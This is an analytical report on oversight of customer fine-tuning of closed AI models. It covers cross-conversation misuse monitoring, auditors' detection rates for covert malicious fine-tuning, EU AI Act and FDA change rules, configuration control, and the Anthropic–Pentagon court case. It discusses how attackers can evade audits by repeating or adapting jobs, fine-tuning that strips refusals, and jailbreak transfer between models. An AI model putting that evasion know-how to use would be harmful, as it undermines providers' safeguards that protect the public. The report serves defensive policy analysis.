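Some misuse is apparent only across several conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from the company's own security staff, but together they could be signs of a planned attack.

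Microsoft looks for patterns of possible misuse in each customer's activity. Its system checks how often its classifiers find harmful content, how severe that content is, and whether the behaviour seems intentional, as when someone repeatedly tries to get around the model's refusals. OpenAI can use an account's recent activity to help decide whether a new request gets extra checks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that keeping a history also helps detect stolen passwords and access keys, which are hard to spot unless the provider can recognise abnormal behaviour.

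The provider can compare a fine-tuned model's share of flagged answers with the base model's share on similar requests. The provider also needs to tell users apart, because one customer's product may serve thousands of people. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that customers attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stands for one user without revealing the person's name. These identifiers can help the provider distinguish one abusive user from a model that gives harmful answers to everybody. However, they are optional and the customer assigns them, so a dishonest customer could spread its own requests over many invented users.

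### Repeated attempts

An account's history should include its fine-tuning jobs. The auditor built by Egler and colleagues detected 56.2 per cent of malicious models at a 1 per cent false positive rate. If somebody submitted three malicious jobs and the audits were independent, the chance of at least one flag would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.562)^3 \approx 0.92$$

That helps only if the provider remembers the flag. On the same assumption, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one of the three jobs passes, and an attacker needs only one. If the provider stops the account at the first flag, the attacker succeeds only if the first job passes, a chance of about 44 per cent. A flag on a later job is also a good reason to recheck the account's models that passed earlier.

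Real attempts are not independent, because the same auditor tends to miss the same things. Suppose the auditor catches half the kinds of attack 90 per cent of the time and the other half 22.4 per cent of the time. The average is still 56.2 per cent, but an attacker who tries the same kind three times has only a 77 per cent chance of being flagged. If the auditor always caught 56.2 per cent of the kinds and never caught the rest, that chance would stay at 56.2 per cent after three tries.

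In general, if $d$ is the detection rate for a particular kind of attack, the chance of at least one flag in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-d)^n\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the kinds of attack people use. For more than one attempt, any variation in $d$ makes this lower than the simple calculation suggests. An attacker can also learn from a rejection and change the next file, or open a new account, in which case the provider has no history unless it can link the two.

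Honest customers build up flags too. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a firm that runs 20 harmless jobs has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one flag if the audits are independent. False positives are also likely to cluster, so a firm that works in Kashmiri might be flagged on nearly every job while most others never are. A first flag should therefore lead to a review rather than a closed account.

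### What happens after a flag

Microsoft reviews a sample of flagged prompts and answers, usually with another AI model. If that model isn't confident enough, authorised employees may review the sample themselves. When the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who normally gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend or end access if the customer doesn't fix it, or if the abuse is severe or repeated.

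OpenAI's published steps for handling high-risk requests apply to GPT-5 and later models. If an organisation repeatedly sends such requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue beyond a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. For some models with advanced hacking abilities, OpenAI may also limit access temporarily while it reviews suspicious activity, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. Its customers can now fine-tune only models older than GPT-5, so it isn't clear that OpenAI would take the same steps for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

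OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which covers AI agents that may be misinterpreting their instructions, says that a flag calls for review and doesn't establish a violation. OpenAI can automatically stop a conversation only if the customer's software preserves the conversation's context in certain ways. The monitor doesn't cover requests sent through the Chat Completions interface, although other safety checks do.

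The provider can also withdraw a fine-tuned model and leave the customer's account open. This suits cases where fine-tuning accidentally made the model less safe, since the customer has done nothing wrong and could train a better version. Withdrawal is quick because the provider holds the only copy of the weights. But it interrupts every product that depends on the model, so a hospital or a shop would need an approved earlier version to fall back on. The provider should keep a copy of the withdrawn model and its training file. Otherwise, nobody can investigate the cause or check whether the flag was a mistake.

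OpenAI may tell customers why it took action against them, and they can challenge some decisions through an appeals form. But OpenAI can also block an individual user's safety identifier when it is highly confident of a violation, and it currently can't unblock one. A student blocked by mistake while using a tutoring app would depend on the app's owner to find another solution.

### Privacy and short retention

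A provider can connect a question asked today with one asked three weeks ago only if it keeps some record of both. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, and the strictest form of this arrangement is called zero data retention. Law firms, banks and hospitals often need such an arrangement because they have promised confidentiality to other people.

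OpenAI's fine-tuning jobs are not eligible for zero data retention. OpenAI stores the uploaded training files until they expire or the customer deletes them, which a dishonest customer could do. But the interfaces customers normally use to talk to a model are eligible, so a provider could have the training file but no record of what people later asked the model.

Microsoft limits human reviewers to flagged content or possible patterns of abuse, and a manager must approve each request for access. It exempts some customers from human review and the related data storage, but may still run automated checks on their requests as they arrive. Microsoft admits that detection may be less accurate for these customers. Only customers managed by a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply, so a two-person firm is unlikely to get the exemption.

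In June 2026 Anthropic decided that its most capable models were too dangerous to offer without records. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, even for business customers that had zero data retention. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read them. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access when, for example, an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Axios quotes Anthropic's prediction that customers would dislike the policy and that it could hurt the business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

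OpenAI didn't follow, and in August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Customers keep the records on their own machines, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across conversations and reports the type and severity of any problem to OpenAI, but not what anyone wrote. The customer can share the text to support an appeal. Anthropic then announced a similar system, developed with more than 100 customers. Its software analyses records that can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, and sends any flags directly to the customer's staff.

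Alerting the customer is a sensible way to catch a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen access key, since the customer wants to know about both. It is much less suitable for covert malicious fine-tuning, where the customer is the suspect. A customer who trained a harmful model on purpose won't investigate the alert and may control the only evidence. OpenAI would at least learn that something was wrong, and it has reserved the right to withdraw zero data retention from specific customers for particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

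Even a provider that keeps everything for 30 days can miss a patient attacker. If a pattern becomes suspicious only after five related requests, an attacker who sends one every ten days will never have five in the log at once. The provider could keep its classifiers' scores for longer than the text. The scores would reveal less about the customer, but they would also give an investigator less evidence. The provider could also require longer retention only for customers' fine-tuned models. A hospital that has promised its patients confidentiality might then have to give up fine-tuning, even though it has better reasons than most customers for wanting privacy.

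## When a modified model needs a new assessment

Providers mostly choose their own checks on fine-tuned models, but the law can require an AI product to be reassessed after a change. Such a law needs a rule for which changes are big enough to require reassessment. The European Union has one rule for general-purpose models, based on how much computing power the change used, and another for AI systems with sensitive uses, based on what the change affects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get future changes approved in advance.

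### The EU's one-third threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform many different tasks. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act classifies the most advanced of these models as posing systemic risk, meaning possible harm on a large scale. Their providers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations (single calculations such as a multiplication).

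A customer who modifies a general-purpose model might become the provider of a new one and take on a provider's duties. The Act doesn't specify when this happens. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission takes the view that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much computing as the original training.

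Customers often don't know how much compute the original training used. If they can't estimate it, they use a threshold of a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$, the level above which the Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for such models.

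These guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission had not published a revised version of the guidelines by May 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 did not change the duties of general-purpose model providers.

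### How far below the threshold most fine-tuning falls

For large language models of a common design, the Commission estimates the number of operations as

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens therefore takes about

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{7} = 6 \times 10^{18}$$

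operations. That is less than a millionth of a $10^{25}$-operation training run. To reach a third of that run, the customer would have to train on about 5.6 trillion tokens, or repeat the job more than 550,000 times.

The model has the same number of weights in both kinds of training, so $P$ cancels out and the rule only compares numbers of tokens. Guo and colleagues badly weakened a Llama model's refusals with five passes through 100 harmless examples. At 200 tokens per example, this would come to 100,000 tokens. If the original training used 10 trillion tokens, the fine-tuning added one hundred-millionth as much.

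The European Commission intended most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses adapt existing models and that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened".

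### Why the Commission counts operations

The Commission calls the amount of computing used in training an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It chose this measure because model size and the amount of training data are combined in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. A customer can calculate the number before training starts, and the guidelines allow an error of up to 30 per cent. A test based on behaviour would require agreement on which behaviours to measure and how.

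The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing. A fixed number of operations would let people change small models much more than large ones before any duties applied. The Commission also expects a modification above the threshold to use enough new data to matter for copyright, and to change the model enough to interest regulators and companies that build on it. It accepts that few modifications reach this level today, but expects more will as customers use more computing.

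The main objection is that computing measures how much training took place, but the effect of training depends heavily on what the model learned. In a study by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, training GPT-4o on wrong answers made it broadly misaligned. Training it on correct answers took roughly as much computing and had no such effect. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because any level that covered the first model would also cover the second.

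The Commission's reasoning about foresight is also open to question. It argues that the modifier should assess how a modification above the threshold changes systemic risk, because the original provider can't reasonably foresee this. That seems to assume the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes, but even the forecasting system that Chen and colleagues built for this purpose was often wrong.

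A shop's chatbot that has lost some of its refusals would rarely pose a systemic risk. For most models, the one-third threshold determines only who has to write documentation, and demanding a copyright policy from every firm that fine-tunes a model to sort support messages would be pointless. The threshold is also only indicative, so a customer whose small modification greatly increased systemic risk could in principle still become a provider. However, the FAQ leaves little room for this because it ties provider status specifically to that figure.

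### Who modifies the model in a fine-tuning service

When the customer chooses the data but the provider runs the training, it is unclear which of them modifies the model. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, and gives fine-tuning through a provider's interface as an example.

If the original provider counts as the modifier, the one-third threshold doesn't apply. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing it takes. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks. These duties would then fall on the company that can inspect the weights and run the tests.

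If the customer counts as the modifier, a typical fine-tuning job is far too small to give the customer a model provider's duties. The original provider would still be responsible for the base model, but it is less clear whether it would have to assess each customer's version. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by the law firm Orrick, says the answer isn't always clear and suggests ways to divide the burden by contract.

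The question may not arise for OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. GPT-4.1 qualifies, and OpenAI plans to shut it down before that deadline. Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned versions running slightly past the deadline, so it could still face the question.

### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

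The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, which include those used in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of some regulated products. An AI system is a product that may contain a general-purpose model and other software. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight, a process called conformity assessment.

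According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a modified system needs a new assessment if the modification is substantial, meaning that the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The law then treats the result as a new system. *Recital 128*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. The recital exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use if the provider determined those changes in advance and the original assessment covered them.

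CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Microsoft and Apple, illustrates the rule with a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video interviews, this is probably a substantial modification. But the retailer might only retrain the software on the past year's applications, which could slightly change how well it treats different groups. Or it might lower the score needed to reach the shortlist, which alters neither the code nor the training data but can still change the risks. Whether such changes are substantial depends partly on how broadly the vendor described the system's future in the original assessment.

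In CERRE's other example, a hospital uses a program that gives each patient a risk score for surgery. The vendor retrains the program under a plan declared in advance, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But a second program uses the score to recommend doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. Both may now perform worse, although nobody has changed them, and assessing only the first program would miss this.

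When a modified product needs a new assessment, EU product guidance lets manufacturers skip tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. For a fine-tuned language model, those aspects are hard to identify.

CERRE warns that defining "substantial modification" too broadly would discourage companies from improving their systems. It also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidance on what counts as one. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council left the definition unchanged but postponed the high-risk rules. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

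### A recruiter's duties and the provider's

Suppose a recruitment firm fine-tunes a closed general-purpose model to rank job applicants in Europe. Its fine-tuning is far below the one-third threshold, so it doesn't become the provider of a general-purpose model. But once the high-risk rules apply, the firm will be the provider of a high-risk system because the system ranks job applicants. This would be true even if the firm had only written a prompt. It will have to assess a product built on a model whose weights it can't see and whose safety training it knows little about.

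The July 2026 law clarifies what the original seller of an AI system owes a firm that turns it into a high-risk one. The seller is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the new provider access for testing where relevant. The seller can avoid these duties by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

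A separate duty applies to companies that supply parts of a high-risk system, now explicitly including AI models. They must have a written agreement with the system's provider covering the information and technical access the provider needs. This duty has no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use. CERRE had asked whether such suppliers could still have to help, and the amendment doesn't resolve this. The amendment also makes breaches of either duty punishable by fines.

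The original provider may not learn that its model has been modified. CERRE finds no direct duty on a modifier to tell the original provider about a change. A fine-tuning service at least knows that the customer has trained a model, but it may not know that the model ranks job applicants.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States generally have to apply to the FDA again before making a significant change to an approved device. This requirement works poorly for AI software that they expect to retrain regularly. A predetermined change control plan lets them ask for approval of future changes in the original application. If the FDA agrees, they can make those changes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December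 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that such a plan should describe the planned modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact.

A hypothetical plan covers software that finds nodules in lung scans. The manufacturer wants to be able to retrain the software on images from new makes of scanner. In the protocol, it specifies how it will collect the images and keep some out of training. The new version must find at least 90 per cent of the nodules in 500 test scans from every make, old and new, without raising more false alarms than the current version. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer identifies the danger that retraining for a new scanner could make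 the software worse at reading images from an older one, and explains how testing each make separately would reveal this.

The retrained version finds 470 of 500 nodules with the new scanner but only 441 (88.2 per cent) with one of the old scanners, so the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. If the manufacturer fixes the problem and the model passes, it can release the update without going back to the FDA.

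The approval covers only what the manufacturer described, so training the software to find broken ribs as well would fall outside the plan, even if it took very little computing. The manufacturer would have to follow the ordinary rules, which generally require a new application for a significant change.

### Size and anticipated effect

The EU's exception for changes planned in the original assessment works much like an FDA plan. Both cover only changes that the developer anticipated and tested, so a large retraining job can qualify while a small change of purpose does not. The threshold for general-purpose models depends instead on the size of the change, so it can be applied without knowing a model's purpose, which is useful when the model has no single purpose.

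A plan protects people better when the people who write it can say what the product should do and measure whether it still does it. The lung software marks nodules on a scan, and experts can check its marks against confirmed diagnoses. CERRE points out that general-purpose AI systems usually have no such initial assessment to compare a changed version against. Even if they did, a plan that covered only the intended changes would miss accidental safety losses in unrelated subjects.

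Anticipating effects also takes more work than counting operations. If every customer fine-tuning on 50 examples had to write an impact assessment, many would give up or copy someone else's. A plan is more practical for a customer who expects to retrain often, because one review can cover many jobs.

### Who could write a plan for a general-purpose model

A device manufacturer can write its own plan because it knows both the software and its medical use. In a fine-tuning service, the provider and the customer each have only part of this knowledge, so neither could write a convincing impact assessment alone. The provider knows how it trained the base model, where the model's safety training is weak and what went wrong in other customers' jobs. The customer knows where the data came from, who will use the model and which mistakes would matter most.

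The provider and the customer could write a plan for future changes together. For example, a firm that sorts support messages might plan to retrain its model every month on new messages with the same four labels. The firm would describe the data and set a minimum accuracy. The provider would keep the base model and training method the same, limit the size of the training file, and run its full set of safety tests each time, including those unrelated to support messages. A job that met these conditions could go ahead without further review. They would need a new plan if the firm wanted the model to write replies or the provider replaced the base model.

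The provider could make this plan much safer by having its own software block any output except the four labels. The model might still mislabel a message, but it couldn't explain how to commit fraud, even if training had removed its refusals. A general assistant is harder to plan for, because "more helpful answers" sets no testable limit and the assistant would be of little use if restricted to a few fixed outputs.

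A joint plan also relies on the customer's honesty. Someone attempting covert malicious fine-tuning could describe a modest purpose and prepare a file to match it. The provider would therefore still have to test for behaviour the customer did not disclose.

Both sides may also have good reasons to withhold information. A hospital may not want the provider's staff to read its records, and a provider may not want to reveal the details of its safety tests. An independent assessor could examine both in confidence and approve the plan. Hiring one would be too expensive for a single small job, but could be affordable for a hospital that plans to retrain its model every month.

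## Does the gate amount to configuration control?

A careful provider with a plan for changes, a set of safety tests and someone to approve the results already has several parts of configuration control. The argument that it can have all of them runs as follows:

1. An organisation has configuration control if nobody can change its product outside a change control procedure.
2. The provider of a closed model can impose such a procedure on every fine-tuning job, because it holds the weights, runs the training, and can refuse or withdraw any result.
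3. Therefore, the provider can govern fine-tuning like any other controlled change.

A provider has more control over a closed model than a carmaker has over a car it has sold. The carmaker can't stop a garage from altering the car, but a customer can change the model's weights only by asking the provider to do it.

The second premise is the weak one, because a provider can have the power to refuse a change without being able to judge it. It could refuse every fine-tuning job without knowing what any of them would have done. The six tests drawn from the engineering standards help to distinguish the power to refuse from the ability to judge.

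### Prompts, tools and models outside the gate

Configuration control requires every change to pass through it, but many changes to a fine-tuned model's behaviour never reach the gate. A shop can rewrite its prompt, replace the returns policy that its software retrieves, or connect the model to a tool that issues refunds. Li and colleagues leave prompts and retrieved content out of their survey of fine-tuning security because neither changes the weights, but both can still cause the model to give a shopper a wrong answer. A new tool can also matter more than new training. If a chatbot already agrees to unjustified refunds, letting it issue them turns a nuisance into a financial loss.

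The provider can answer that it never agreed to control the shop's whole product. Engineers choose which items to control, and a brake manufacturer, for example, doesn't approve changes to the headlights. On this view, the provider controls the weights, and the customer controls the prompt, the documents and the tools. OpenAI has been pushing customers toward this division. It scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the text into their own application code, where their version control can cover it.

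This is a fair division of work, but it leaves nobody responsible for how the parts work together. A provider that tested the model without a refund tool has no evidence about how it behaves with one, and the shop may assume that the provider's tests still apply. Each party has to tell the other when its part changes.

Open-weight models avoid the gate altogether. Li and colleagues describe the open sharing of added weights and merged models as commonplace, so people can often download somebody else's fine-tuning instead of doing their own. The gate therefore can't control every AI model in the world, but configuration control only aims to let an organisation answer for its own product. A carmaker can achieve it even though hobbyists build cars from kits. Likewise, the provider of a closed model can pass this test for changes to the weights. How much safer that makes the public depends on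 what people can do with the models they download.

### Repeating a job exactly

The organisation must also identify and record each change. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the record a customer gets has 19 fields, including the base model, the training file, the method and its settings, the number of tokens used in training, and the random seed, which OpenAI generates if the customer doesn't choose one. No field holds the safety test results or the name of anyone who approved the release, though OpenAI may keep these internally. The customer can attach up to 16 labelled notes, which is enough to record its own change request number and approver.

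Even with a complete record, an engineer may not be able to rebuild the same model from scratch. OpenAI states that the same seed and settings "should produce the same results, but may differ in rare cases". In other systems the differences aren't rare. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports that a small model's accuracy varied about as much across three training runs with the same seed as across six with different seeds (standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.25 points).

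One cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, $(1000 + 4) + 4$ comes to 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, while $1000 + (4 + 4)$ comes to 1,010. Graphics chips add many numbers at once in an order that can vary, and each training step starts from the slightly different results of the step before.

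Software can force the chips to work in a fixed order, but *AQLoRA* did not use this setting. A provider that spreads large jobs over changing hardware may find a fixed order hard to enforce.

A provider could reply that it doesn't need to repeat a job if it has kept the result. A foundry identifies a casting by the number stamped on it and doesn't have to be able to pour an identical one. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, supports this. The researchers had not fixed the random seed, so nobody could repeat their training exactly, but the saved weights reproduced every analysis exactly.

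Saved weights establish which model a customer used, but not why it behaves as it does. If a model turns out to be harmful, an investigator will want to know whether the training file would produce the same harm again or chance played a part. Chance can matter a good deal. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues report, a small Llama model trained on the same data scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed.

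A provider should therefore treat every retrained model as a new version and test it again, even if the file and settings are identical. A provider that does this and stores the weights can identify each change well. Outsiders can't tell how well it records its decisions.

### Effects that nobody can trace

Configuration control requires someone to assess a change's effects beforehand, and the provider's case is weakest on this requirement. Researchers tested an AI auditor on eight published attacks, and it caught a little over half of the malicious models at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Even harmless training can weaken refusals in unrelated subjects.

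An assessment can also mislead if the test cases are too similar to the training data. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained small models to label requests as safe or unsafe. On requests from the same collection as the training data, these models beat a model with 8 billion weights that was given only instructions. But they flagged 27 to 66 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful, while the larger model flagged 2 to 3 per cent.

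Defenders of the gate can point out that engineers rarely have certainty either. A braking test at 60 kilometres per hour is only a sample, and a drug trial can miss a rare side effect, but both still count as evidence.

That comparison works for accidental safety loss but less well for covert malicious fine-tuning, because an attacker looks for a file that the checks miss. A carmaker whose supplier forges strength certificates has a similar problem, and has to test the parts itself and investigate the supplier. A provider also can't rely on one strong check to make up for the others. In Li and colleagues' experiments, defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another stage.

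The provider can make a narrow model easier to check by limiting it to a few fixed outputs. It can also test a general assistant, but it can't say how much the tests miss, so for such a model the gate only partly amounts to configuration control.

### Evidence that the customer can't see

Configuration control requires release to depend on evidence. OpenAI and Microsoft meet this requirement because they don't deploy a model that fails the safety tests. But the test results give customers limited evidence for justifying their own products to others. A recruitment firm, for example, can show a regulator that its model passed Microsoft's tests in four named categories, but it can't show how close the model came to failing because it doesn't receive a score.

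Providers have good reason to keep the test requests secret, because a dishonest customer who knew them could train a model to behave well on exactly those. They could still disclose the subjects, the number of requests, the pass mark and the score, much as schools publish an exam's syllabus and pass mark but not its questions. An independent assessor could see the requests themselves. Exact scores would give an attacker some help by showing whether each attempt came closer than the last, so the provider could give customers a range instead, or reserve exact scores for those it has vetted.

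The customer can also gather evidence about its own task, which it understands better than the provider does, and should keep that evidence on its own systems. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of its evaluation tool and stored prompts for the same day, so a customer had to move its test history elsewhere or risk losing the evidence for models still in service. The provider passes this test for its own decision, but how well the customer can justify its product depends on how much the provider discloses.

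### Taking a change back

A provider can quickly stop serving a fine-tuned model, whereas a carmaker issuing a recall has to find every car and persuade its owner to bring it in. The provider loses this advantage once the model has been downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies.

Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what it has already done, just as a recall doesn't undo past accidents. A wrong answer may be in a patient's notes or in a program that a customer has released. The provider knows which account received the answer, but not what the customer did with it. To know what to check, the customer needs a record of which answers came from which version.

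The customer also needs an earlier version to return to. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with their base model, so this year's version and last year's will become unavailable on the same day if they share a base. The provider of a closed model therefore passes this test only while it keeps the base model running.

### A baseline on the provider's schedule

GPT-4.1 will have been available for about 21 months when OpenAI shuts it down in January 2027, and a customer may want to use a product for much longer. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown. But it can also shorten its usual notice periods for safety or compliance reasons.

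When OpenAI retires a model, it announces a date, names a replacement, and advises customers to run representative requests through both models before they switch. A supplier that quietly fits weaker brakes does none of this. A provider could therefore argue that retirement is an orderly change, since a baseline may change if the change goes through the control. But the customer has no say in OpenAI's decision, and the customer's evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one.

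Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how far such evidence carries over from one model to another. They started with 75 base models that another group had trained, three on each of 25 collections of text. They made two safety-trained versions of each, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. They then sent every model about 3,200 requests designed to get past safety training, collected 20 answers to each, and compared which requests succeeded on which models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models had the same pattern of failures.

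| Pair of models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same base model, safety examples in a different order | 0.984 |
| Different base models trained on the same text | 0.811 |
| Different base models trained on different text | 0.779 |

Models from the same base thus have nearly the same weak points, while models from different bases have noticeably different ones, even if the developer used the same text and safety training for both. The researchers also repeated one base model's training from its original seed on their own machines. The resulting model was hardly more like the original than one trained from a different seed. A provider that deletes a base model may therefore be unable to recreate it, even with complete records.

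The choice of text accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in overall failure rates between models, and the base model for 32 per cent. An average failure rate may therefore carry over to a new base model better than a list of known failures does.

These models had only 1 billion weights, but a customer that moves from GPT-4.1 to its replacement faces a bigger change, because the two are different products rather than repeat runs of the same training. The customer should repeat all its safety tests, including the ones the old model passed easily. The provider can meet its own standards for configuration control and still leave the customer without a stable baseline, unless their contract fixes how long the base model will stay available.

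### When the customer fears the provider's control

The provider's power over the weights is the main argument for the gate. The Pentagon treated the same kind of power as a danger, and in September 2026 a US appeals court accepted that view.

Anthropic's contract terms barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded a term allowing all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. In March the defence secretary determined that using Claude was a significant supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes one of the stated reasons, the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September.

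Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" a change to Claude's design that would stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court noted that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

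Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". In a parallel case in California, its lawyer told the court that the company can't alter Claude once it is running on government systems. The government's lawyer didn't dispute this but argued that Anthropic might manipulate future updates, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports.

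The majority was not satisfied, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". A customer can keep an old version and know what it has, or take new ones and depend on the provider's choices. Testing each update before it goes live would reveal a fault or a new restriction, but it wouldn't make the provider supply a function it has decided to withhold.

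The judges disagreed about whether motive matters. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read the word "manipulate" in the law as covering skilful control of a product, whatever the intention behind it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at subversive and deceptive acts. She objected that the majority's reading would turn any contractor willing to enforce its contract terms into a risk. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in the case, calls the precedent troubling.

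The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it. In August, the California court set aside a separate designation of Anthropic under a different law.

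The case wasn't about a fine-tuning service, and the judges gave the Pentagon extra deference because national security was involved. A hospital couldn't expect the same deference. But a fine-tuning service has the same underlying problem. Unlike a carmaker, which is responsible for the cars whose changes it approves, an AI provider approves changes to a model that somebody else's product depends on.

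An unhappy customer can switch providers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer made a similar argument in court, saying the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs. Switching is easiest before a product depends on the model. Afterwards, the customer needs a new base model and a full round of tests.

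A contract can reduce the customer's risk by specifying a fixed model version, requiring the provider to give notice of changes and reasons for a withdrawal, and setting out what the customer can fall back on. But it shouldn't take away the provider's power to refuse or withdraw a model, because that power also protects other people from a dishonest customer.

### Three possible verdicts

One argument for regarding the gate as full configuration control is that the standards require an orderly procedure and competent judgement, but not perfect foresight. A provider meets those requirements if it stores and tests every version, records the decision and can reverse it. The argument is convincing for a narrow product, such as a support-desk classifier that can output only four labels and runs on a base model the provider has promised to keep for a fixed term. It is much less convincing for a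 general assistant.

The gate is more than access control if the provider assesses the change itself, by studying the training file, forming a hypothesis about what the model will learn from it and testing the finished model accordingly. It is only access control if the provider decides which customers to admit, checks their files for forbidden material and runs the same test on every model, without connecting a new job with the same customer's earlier failures. Such a provider doesn't know what a change will do, so its approval amounts to giving permission.

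The remaining possibility is partial control with a statement of the residual risk, which is the risk left after all the checks. The provider controls which changes enter service, can reverse them, and discloses what it can't assess. A useful statement would give each check's detection rate and false positive rate, the attacks and honest jobs used to measure them, the subjects left untested, and the name of the person who accepted the residual risk. Without these details, a provider could use a warning that AI models can be unpredictable to excuse almost anything. The statement must also be able to affect decisions, for example by keeping a poorly understood model out of medical work.

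A well-run, general-purpose service can achieve only partial control today. However, OpenAI's and Microsoft's fine-tuning guides don't give detection rates for their checks. A customer relying only on these guides can confirm that access control exists, but has to take much of the rest on trust.

### A hospital's triage assistant

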